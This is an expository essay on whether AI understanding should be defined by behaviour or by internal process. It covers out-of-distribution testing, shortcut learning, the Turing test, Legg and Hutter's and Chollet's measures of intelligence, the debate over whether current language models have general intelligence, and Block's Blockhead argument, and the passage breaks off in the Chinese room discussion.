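# Functional and mechanistic accounts of understanding in AI, and what out-of-distribution tests can show

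## What the dispute is about

Research on machine understanding asks whether, and in what sense, an artificial intelligence (AI) system can understand something such as a language, a disease or the way objects fall. The philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists who work on this question disagree about what understanding is, as well as about the facts. Some hold that understanding consists in what a system can do, and others that it consists in what happens inside the system as it does those things. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from tests, and the test people propose most often uses cases unlike the data the system learned from.

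*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) opens with two imaginary programs that show where the two sides disagree. Each program takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of measured distances and returns the matching entry. EQUATION has no table and computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds that gives ½ × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres, and for three seconds 44.1 metres.

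Both answers are slightly too large for a real object because the formula ignores air resistance. A ball with a terminal speed of 40 metres per second falls about 18.9 metres in its first two seconds, and a careful experimenter would have recorded that distance in LOOK-UP's table. The table can therefore be more accurate than the formula. In the example, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the questions on an assessment right and EQUATION gets 76%.

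Two scientists now look at the results. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode concludes that EQUATION does, because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about that is at best implicit in a list of them. The two agree on every number. They could read both programs line by line and still disagree, because they differ over what the score is. For Dr Benchmark a good score is at least part of what understanding consists in. For Dr Decode it is only a sign of understanding, and in this case a misleading one. Chen and colleagues describe this as the difference between what constitutes understanding and what merely offers evidence of it. (A high reading on a thermometer is evidence of a fever. A high body temperature is the fever.)

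Dr Benchmark holds a simple version of a functional account, in which understanding consists in a system's abilities or behaviour, including what it would do in untested cases. The best-known related idea is the Turing test of whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation. Dr Decode holds a mechanistic account, in which understanding consists in a system's internal representations and procedures. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, leads many people towards this view. Chen and colleagues call the two accounts ability-based and model-based.

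A functional theorist doesn't have to prefer LOOK-UP. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing if nobody measured that time. If someone added ten questions about times missing from the table to an original assessment of 100, LOOK-UP would still have 83 right answers, now out of 110, or 75.5%. EQUATION would overtake it by keeping up its old rate of 76%. A functional theorist who cares about the whole range of times can therefore prefer EQUATION as firmly as Dr Decode does, but because of the answers it would give rather than because it represents distance as depending on the square of time.

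The dispute is partly about the word "understanding". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces many debates about AI understanding to different assumptions about what understanding requires, more than to disagreement about the evidence, but it adds that clarifying the concepts cannot by itself determine whether a given system understands. People with no interest in the word still face the question. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. The model may have scored 95% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for medical diagnosis, but it could have done so by relying heavily on superficial cues, and the doctor consulted it because the case was unusual. They conclude that the doctor has to ask about the process that produced the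 diagnosis.

One can dispute that last step. Chen and colleagues grant that performance may matter most where an AI system is simply a tool. But the doctor needs to know how the system will perform on this patient, who was not in any benchmark, so even someone who cares only about results needs some way to infer from the tested cases to an untested one.

### Three meanings of "functional"

The word "functional" causes a good deal of confusion here, since three groups of people use it for three different things.

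In discussions of AI, "understanding" usually refers to ability. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, defines functional understanding as roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and contrasts it with human-like understanding, which for Lin involves a body and experience. (A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to follow instructions and to reason.) When other writers ask whether a system's understanding is human-like, they mean more narrowly whether it reaches its answers by the kind of process people use. One can ask this without settling anything about bodies or experience.

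In philosophy of mind, functionalist theories identify a mental state by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). A deliberately simplified version defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* compares mental states to mousetraps. Anything that can catch or kill mice is a mousetrap, whether by spring or by glue, whereas a diamond has to be made of carbon.

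Functionalism defines a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, so what happens inside the system matters as well as how it behaves. Functionalists therefore reject behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than dispositions to behave. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they typically allow that different inner states could produce the same behaviour. They disregard the material a system is made of. LOOK-UP has the same causal organisation on a laptop as on a stack of index cards, but its organisation differs from EQUATION's even when both run on the same laptop. A functionalist can therefore agree with Dr Decode.

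Some of the confusion comes from the history of functionalism in AI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recounts how the functionalism that Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960 led AI researchers to aim for "functional equivalence" between a mental faculty and a program. The most radical of them held that matching inputs and outputs was enough, which turned a theory about the causal roles of inner states into a theory about behaviour alone.

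Psychologists use the terms in a third way. *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, by Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, contrasts two ways in which people understand things. A fawn has white spots because of its genes and prenatal environment (the mechanistic explanation) and to hide from predators on sun-flecked ground (the functional one). An alarm clock beeps because a circuit closes, and it beeps to wake its owner. The wording is nearly identical to that of the AI debate, but this distinction is about whether people explain things by parts or by purpose. A person can easily hold both explanations of the same clock, and the distinction has no bearing on whether EQUATION understands falling.

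### Training data and test data

Anyone can find out how LOOK-UP and EQUATION work by reading their code. This isn't possible with modern AI systems, because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers. Its developers train it by showing it examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and using an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers so that the errors shrink. After training, they know which examples they used and how well the network does on them, but that isn't enough to know what rule it has learned.

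The obvious worry is that a network has memorised its training examples. The *Generalization* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam. Ellie memorises the answers to past papers, while Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns that give the right answer 90% of the time. Ellie scores 100% and beats Irene if the exam reuses old questions, but if every question is new, Irene might still score 90% while Ellie freezes. The standard precaution is a held-out test, in which developers exclude a random set of examples from training and test the network on them afterwards.

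What a held-out test measures has an exact statement. Examples come with certain probabilities, and those probabilities make up the training distribution, P. If a network computes f, and ℓ measures how wrong the output f(x) is when the right answer is y, then the training error is the average of ℓ over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

People care about the generalisation error, the average of ℓ over an unlimited number of further examples drawn from P. Nobody can compute it, but the average over held-out examples estimates it. This estimate applies only to P. According to the textbook, it implies nothing about the system's error on examples from another distribution Q without further assumptions about how P and Q are related.

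Examples drawn from P are in-distribution even when the network has never seen them. Examples drawn from a different distribution, or of a kind the training data did not contain, are out-of-distribution (OOD). If the times in LOOK-UP's table were drawn at random between zero and ten seconds, then 2.5 seconds is in-distribution even though it is not in the table. LOOK-UP still fails on it, so an ordinary held-out test is enough to detect a pure memoriser.

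Testing a model on new examples from the same distribution as its training data won't catch a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers in familiar cases by tracking something merely correlated with what makes them right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to classify the pictures by position rather than shape. The held-out pictures couldn't reveal this because position predicted the answer in them just as well as it had in training.

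*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses the same design. Its models could solve a task either by learning a rule or by learning which tokens (units of text) usually fill which role. At test time the experimenters reversed those pairings, so relying on them gave wrong answers. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well when their training data had no bias toward particular pairings, and failed the reversed test when the bias was total. Models trained on a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias. Whether a model learned the rule or the pairings seems to have depended on how varied its training data were.

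It is hard to know what lies outside the training data of large commercial models, because they are trained on so much text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a small model. Its experimenters train the model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then add typing errors to the test stories. This makes it clear what lies outside the training data, but it means studying a toy model instead of a commercial one.

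### From answers to function, from function to process

All these tests rely on two separate inferences. The first is from the observed answers to the function the system computes. "Function" is meant in the mathematical sense, as the complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs, whatever steps produce it. The second is from that function to the process, meaning the steps and representations by which the system gets from input to output.

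Systems that give the same answers on a test can still compute different functions. If LOOK-UP has entries only for falls of one, two and three seconds in a vacuum, it and EQUATION both return 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres for those times. An observer who has seen only these answers cannot tell whether the system that produced them would return 30.6 metres for 2.5 seconds or nothing at all. The system could also be using the formula d = 4.9t² + (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), which gives the same three answers because the added part is zero at those times. At four seconds, however, this formula gives 84.4 metres, while EQUATION gives 78.4. It is possible to build another formula of this sort for any number of observed answers, so that it fits them all but gives wrong distances at other times.

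That gap closes completely if the only permitted questions are whole numbers of seconds from one to ten and LOOK-UP has all ten entries, each agreeing exactly with the formula. The two programs then compute the same function, so they give the same answer to every permitted question, and an observer who has asked all ten knows the function with certainty. The processes still differ, because one program fetches a stored number while the other squares and multiplies. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) call such systems "weakly equivalent", an older term from cognitive science, and hold that this equivalence gives no information about the processes behind the behaviour. That is right as a point of logic, but in practice size can make some processes implausible. For example, a table covering every millisecond of an hour would need 3.6 million entries.

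Ruling out a table would not be enough to identify a program as EQUATION. Galileo found that the distances a body falls from rest in successive seconds are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 and so on through the odd numbers. A program could use that rule to add 4.9, 14.7 and 24.5 and return 44.1 metres for three seconds. It would handle any whole number of seconds without squaring anything or storing any distance beyond the first.

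The same choice comes up for real systems. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether LLMs work entirely by memorisation and a kind of probabilistic table look-up, or partly by processing internal representations of the sort that cognitive scientists posit in people and animals. Yetman treats this as a question about which algorithm the models run, and argues that they rely partly on such representations.

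How much someone must infer to judge whether a system understands depends on their account of understanding. On a functional account, they need only infer from the system's answers which function it computes. Knowing the function tells them what the system would do in every case, tested or not. On a mechanistic account, they must also find out which process computes that function. They can try to infer the function from the answers and then the process from the function, or they can examine the system's internals directly.

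## Accounts that define understanding by what a system can do

Anyone who holds a functional account has to say which abilities count. The best-known proposals disagree about this, and several define thinking or intelligence rather than understanding. They belong together because they all define their terms by what a system does, or would do, regardless of what happens inside it.

### The imitation game

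In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think, but he did not try to define "think". He argued that if ordinary usage settled the meaning, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with one about a party game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which from their typed answers. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and may lie to do so, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

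The criterion therefore compares two error rates. If interrogators misidentify the man in 30% of games, the machine has to fool them in about 30%. Most later versions drop the man and the woman and ask interrogators to tell a machine from a person, so a score of 50% means they can't. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports that in one such test in March 2025, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. A perfect copy of a person would score 50%, so the interrogators must have expected people to write in a way that the machine matched better than the people did.

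Critics have long complained that the Turing test depends on its judges. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, mention a judge who took a human for a machine because the judge thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. They also point out that a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic, which has more to do with seeming human than with being intelligent. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks Turing mostly meant the test as a device in a philosophical argument, and that people who treat it as a goal for AI have misread him.

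### A score over all environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would work for a dog, a robot or a program with nothing human about it. Informally, they take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns each part of that phrase into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence score. The formula represents the agent, π, only as a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on what the agent has observed and done so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and a number, the reward, which stands in for a goal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one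 head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over all the ways the interaction could go. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The Σ adds up the results for the infinitely many such environments that a computer program could describe.

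The remaining term is a weight based on K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 20 bits gets 1/1,024 the weight of one with a complexity of 10.

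Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 0.125, 0.03125 and about 0.00098. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.00098. An agent that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the 10-bit one would score about 0.078, 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

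The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that an agent that bets on simple patterns will do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights largely determine how agents rank. Legg and Hutter concede that program lengths depend on the choice of a reference computer, and that a different choice can change the order of two agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for very capable ones.

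They call their approach "unabashedly functional". Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and they answer that they don't care how an agent gets a high score. They respond similarly to Searle's Chinese room. Whether the room understands Chinese matters to them only so far as it affects measurable performance, and they doubt that anyone could define "understanding" if its presence had no measurable effects.

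Nobody can compute K exactly, so nobody can compute Υ. Legg and Hutter reply that they have offered a definition, not a test, and compare it to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of statistical tests, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to use a strict definition and accept that any test will fall short of it. A practical test would run the agent on a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that doing so isn't straightforward.

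### Skill and what it cost

Chollet objects to measures of skill because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like, either by building in knowledge or by training it on unlimited data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising to each task by the sum of the knowledge the system started with (its priors) and the experience it has had, then averages the result over a range of tasks.

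If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 1,000 games and the other after 10 million, they are equally skilled, but Chollet would rank the first as far more intelligent. A program whose training already covers everything in the test scores zero on his measure, however many answers it gets right, because the difficulty of generalising is zero. Novelty is part of what Chollet means by intelligence, whereas for Turing or Dr Benchmark new questions are only a precaution against cheating.

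This also explains why people wrongly took skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that they could have used to learn many other things. A chess program can play well without that ability because its programmers did the learning. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range. He grants that performance is the right measure when people only want the system to do the specified task.

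Legg and Hutter's formula gives some credit for fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns. But it doesn't penalize an agent for starting with built-in strategies. An agent that came with good strategies for thousands of simple environments would get a high Υ, while Chollet's definition would rate it lower for having them. His definition is still about what a system can do, but applying it requires facts about the system's past that aren't in its answers. Those facts are hard to get for an LLM trained on a large share of the text on the internet.

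To measure intelligence in this sense, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require only the kind of knowledge people are born with. Later versions include ARC-AGI-3. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, and that Chollet's may be so narrow that the benchmark measures skill at one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. That view seems fair. A scholar who learned slowly and now knows a great deal surely understands the subject, whether or not we call the scholar intelligent.

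### Abilities that make up understanding

The later Wittgenstein held that someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, and that no particular representation in the head is necessary. In the philosophy of science, James Woodward ties understanding to what he calls "what if things had been different?" questions. As Chen and colleagues explain in *Machine understanding*, a person who understands a system in this sense can anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect others.

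EQUATION, the program that computes ½gt², does only moderately well by this standard. It can calculate how far an object would have fallen in three seconds instead of two. It cannot calculate how far the object would have fallen on the Moon, where g is about 1.6 m/s², because its only input is time. Anyone who can read the formula can work out that the answer for two seconds is 3.2 metres. A version that accepted g as a second input would answer more of Woodward's questions and would, on his view, have a better claim to understand falling.

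Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), gives a list. Suppose the milk went sour because someone left it in a warm kitchen. To understand why it went sour, a person has to be able to do the following:

- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- infer from the warm kitchen that the milk would go sour
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as cream left in a hot car
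- give the warm kitchen as the reason, when told that the milk went sour
- give the right reason in a similar case, when told that the cream went sour

A person who had memorised one sentence about milk and kitchens could meet some of these conditions. The two that mention similar cases are meant to rule out such a person. Hills doesn't say how similar the cases have to be, and a list like this probably can't. Cream in a car is close to milk in a kitchen. Wine turning to vinegar is less similar, and someone who knows nothing about wine may still understand what happened to the milk.

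Daniel Dennett applied the same kind of thinking to minds in general. One can predict what a chess program will do by tracing the voltages in its circuits, or by working from what its code is designed to do. One can also suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, see that its queen is under attack, and predict that it will move the queen. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

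In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett held that minds are real patterns in behaviour. A pattern is real, on his account, if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. Saying that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees adds almost nothing, because a description of its switch is just as short and predicts as much. But predicting the behaviour of a person or a strong chess program without referring to wants would take an enormous calculation.

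### What a system does and what it would do

Almost every proposal above defines a disposition, a fact about what would happen under certain conditions, even if they never occur. A glass is fragile, for example, even if nobody ever drops it. Woodward asks about cases that never came up, Hills lists things a person *can* do, and Dennett's predictions are of behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Υ adds up performance in infinitely many environments, nearly all of which nobody will ever run. Turing's criterion also covers more than a single game, because it concerns how often the interrogator goes wrong over many games.

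There are good reasons not to define understanding by actual performance instead. Someone who answers ten true-or-false questions by flipping a coin will get them all right once in 1,024 attempts on average, and on that attempt the definition would not distinguish them from a student who knows the subject. The definition also implies that a network never used after training understands nothing, and that it would begin to understand arithmetic when first given a sum.

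In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. Any sensible player soon says yes every time. But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, and a player not bright enough to spot the pattern may happen to say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count the sensible player as more intelligent, because for them intelligence means choosing what is likely to work given what one knows.

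Some philosophers think a disposition to succeed isn't enough either. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter contrasts an experienced painter with a child who slaps paint on a canvas and happens to make the same movements. Only the painter shows skill. The commenter takes a skill to be a disposition to succeed *intentionally*, which requires the system to represent itself as doing one thing in order to achieve another. If that is right, an account of skill has to include inner representation. A functional theorist can reply that the two would behave differently if someone asked for a second picture, or for the same one with the light coming from the left. This reply works for the painter and the child, but it wouldn't work in every case if two systems could match in all their dispositions and still differ in skill.

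### The argument that current models have general intelligence

The most prominent recent use of a functional account is Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. (Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and not the Chen of *Machine understanding*. The others work in computer science, linguistics and philosophy.) The argument comes down to five premises:

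1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is a functional property. It consists in having cognitive abilities across enough domains and at enough depth, and clear cases such as people show what counts as enough.
3. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human kind of mind or superhuman ability.
4. We infer it in other people from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
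5. LLMs have shown behaviour that meets this standard.

The comment concludes that LLMs have general intelligence. For its last premise, it describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, which Johnson sets out. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen, Belkin and colleagues placed the leading models of the time at the expert tier. They didn't think general intelligence required the superhuman tier, since few people reach it.

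Some critics dislike the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. In the blog post *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus calls such intelligence a tangle of related abilities and warns against treating it as one sort of thing, which the history of intelligence testing makes tempting. Magnus's answer is that AI has it in one sense and not in another. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have assumed that people have general intelligence, and points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title. The *Nature* comment sets this doubt aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. It also grants that there is no sharp line, but holds that people can still recognise clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.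 This is a reasonable answer to vagueness, but it doesn't address Magnus's worry. If the abilities are a tangle, a system can be far above people in some and far below in others, and comparing it with a person and a calculator doesn't tell us what to call it.

Other objections are about which abilities belong on the list. In their comment, Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story notes at Daily Nous that they then dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric, although their own starting definition is about human tasks, some of which involve moving around. They reply to such demands with the example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Will Conner finds the comparison unfair, since Hawking had a body and goals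 of his own. Conner also thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. These objections don't dispute functional accounts as such, since forming goals is something a system does and Conner could add it to a functional list.

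The sharpest disagreement of this kind is over whether it matters that LLMs need vastly more text than a child does to learn a language. The *Nature* comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet's definition is meant to distinguish them, and by that definition the slower learner may well be less intelligent. Elisa Freschi makes a similar point at Daily Nous, arguing that a baby learns from so little language that it must be recognising patterns, while an LLM learns through the sheer amount of data. So whether LLMs have general intelligence depends partly on which of two functional definitions is used, even before considering how LLMs work.

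Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects the premise that general intelligence is functional. He argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any task done through a keyboard, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. When another commenter at Daily Nous asks whether any output could be good enough to count by itself, Maudlin says no. He adds that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but that this makes no difference because the point is conceptual. Legg and Hutter would accept the table as intelligent. There is a similar disagreement about world models. Ali Hasan quotes a comment as holding that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, which is close to Woodward's test. Hasan objects that this view conflicts with the Chinese room argument without answering it.

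Maudlin also argues against the premise that we should judge machines as we judge people. This second argument doesn't depend on intuitions about tables. Shoppers can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant. If they learned that many people had been making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we infer intelligence from conversation partly because we know that the speaker is a person with a normal brain and no phone to consult. Maudlin argues that using this information is good reasoning, not bias against machines.

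A functional theorist should take this seriously too. Chollet makes a similar point about chess. People who play chess well also tend to be able to learn other things, so we can infer a broad ability from a narrow performance. We learned that connection from people, and nothing guarantees that it holds for an LLM. The same exam result can therefore support a broader conclusion about a person than about a program, which complicates the premise that we should judge machines and people alike.

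The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the argument confuses how we detect intelligence with what intelligence is. The five premises can avoid this confusion, because one defines general intelligence by breadth and depth and another is only about evidence. A critic then has to say which of these two premises is wrong.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) challenges the evidence for "functionalism", his name for what others call a functional account. Engineers build LLMs to produce language that looks like the product of thought, so he thinks it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. "Circular" is too strong. A student who has prepared for an exam can still fail it, so a pass is still some evidence. But preparing for the test does weaken that evidence. In *Machine understanding*, Chen and colleagues cite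 Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Salvaggio himself allows that the gap between doing and seeming to do hardly matters in some work. For example, code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

### Which ability a record supports

Even someone who accepts every premise about what intelligence is must still infer an ability from a finite number of successes. Statistics helps with part of this inference. If a system has an error rate of 1% on some range of questions, the chance that it will answer 300 randomly chosen ones correctly is about 5%. So 300 correct answers in a row are decent evidence that the error rate on that range is below 1%.

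A held-out test result covers only the range its questions came from. That range is hard to identify, because the same 300 questions could come from one exam board's archive, from the law of one country, or from legal problems in general. Chen and colleagues raise this problem using EQUATION, which predicts falls in a vacuum very well. One could credit it with some understanding of falling objects, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Both descriptions fit everything it has done so far, but they give different predictions for a feather in a breeze. A poor score can also mislead, since it may hide an ability that would show under different conditions, as when someone who is good at arithmetic sits a test in a language they can't read.

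More tests help narrow down which ability a system has, provided they include cases where the candidate abilities would lead to different answers. LLMs can pass the bar exam, which might show that they can apply published law to written facts, or that they can decide cases as a court would. In a discussion on his blog, Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter says law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models learn from written decisions, while judges, especially on appeal, often decide for reasons they don't write down. An exam that covers only the written law can't distinguish between the two abilities.

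## Accounts that define understanding by what happens inside

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even if only one of them was intelligent. Block used the example of a gigantic look-up table, which he argued would not be intelligent however well it performed. Legg and Hutter were content to call such a table intelligent if it performed well enough.

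### Block's conversation machine

Block begins by improving his opponents' definition. He drops the Turing test's judge, because judges can be gullible or prejudiced. He also defines intelligence by what a system has the capacity to do, because a single result can be a fluke and an intelligent person who is paralysed or playing dumb may show no sign of intelligence. Under the improved definition, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. (By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.) Critics of behaviourism had long pointed out that a perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any. The new definition seems to avoid this objection, because it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without having it.

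Block's machine is meant to do exactly that. Suppose a conversation lasts an hour, and the two parties take turns to type one sentence each. There are only so many words in English and only so much that anyone can type in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and keeps every conversation in which the second party's remarks make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They record the results on tape, and the machine then works as follows:

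1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. Whatever the interrogator types, the tape holds a sensible reply, so the machine meets the improved definition. But Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. The argument also applies beyond typed conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver only a series of black and white dots, so the number of things it could see in an hour would be finite too, and programmers could in principle list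 a response to each.

The table would be enormous. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each remark. The number of branches then depends only on the interrogator's 50 sentences, but it is still about 10⁷⁵⁰.

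Block argues that such a machine only has to be logically possible, even if it could never be built, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. Someone who defines gold as any yellow metal is wrong even if no other yellow metal happens to exist. He adds that a cut-down version might be feasible. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a smaller tree with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning people's remarks back into questions. Many people would get bored and ramble in a long test, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do could be simpler.

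The reply counts against defining understanding by behaviour, but it doesn't make behaviour weaker evidence of understanding. Nobody could build a table with 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so an hour of sensible conversation on unpredictable subjects is excellent evidence that the speaker isn't using one.

Daniel Dennett suggested that the definition also require a system to reply sensibly without its search growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. That seems to exclude Blockhead. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition concedes his point, because how a system searches is a fact about its insides.

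Block says that all the intelligence Blockhead exhibits belongs to its programmers. A critic may object that one could say this of any machine that people design. Block replies that if Blockhead makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in that conversation, whereas a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could make a pun that nobody had thought of. That machine's intelligence would be its own, just as a person's is even if skilful parents did much to produce it. Block adds in a footnote that Blockhead would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come together by a cosmic accident, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

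The argument rests on the claim in that footnote that intelligent processing must have a certain "richness". Block admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he needs only one clear case of a system that lacks it. If he is right, a system's internal processing matters to whether it is intelligent, but we still don't know what kind of processing is required.

### Why the Chinese room is a different argument

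Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't. The program gave the same answer, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story.

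Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He follows English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are a story, information about restaurants, and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To people outside, his Chinese answers look as good as his English ones, but he understands only the English ones.

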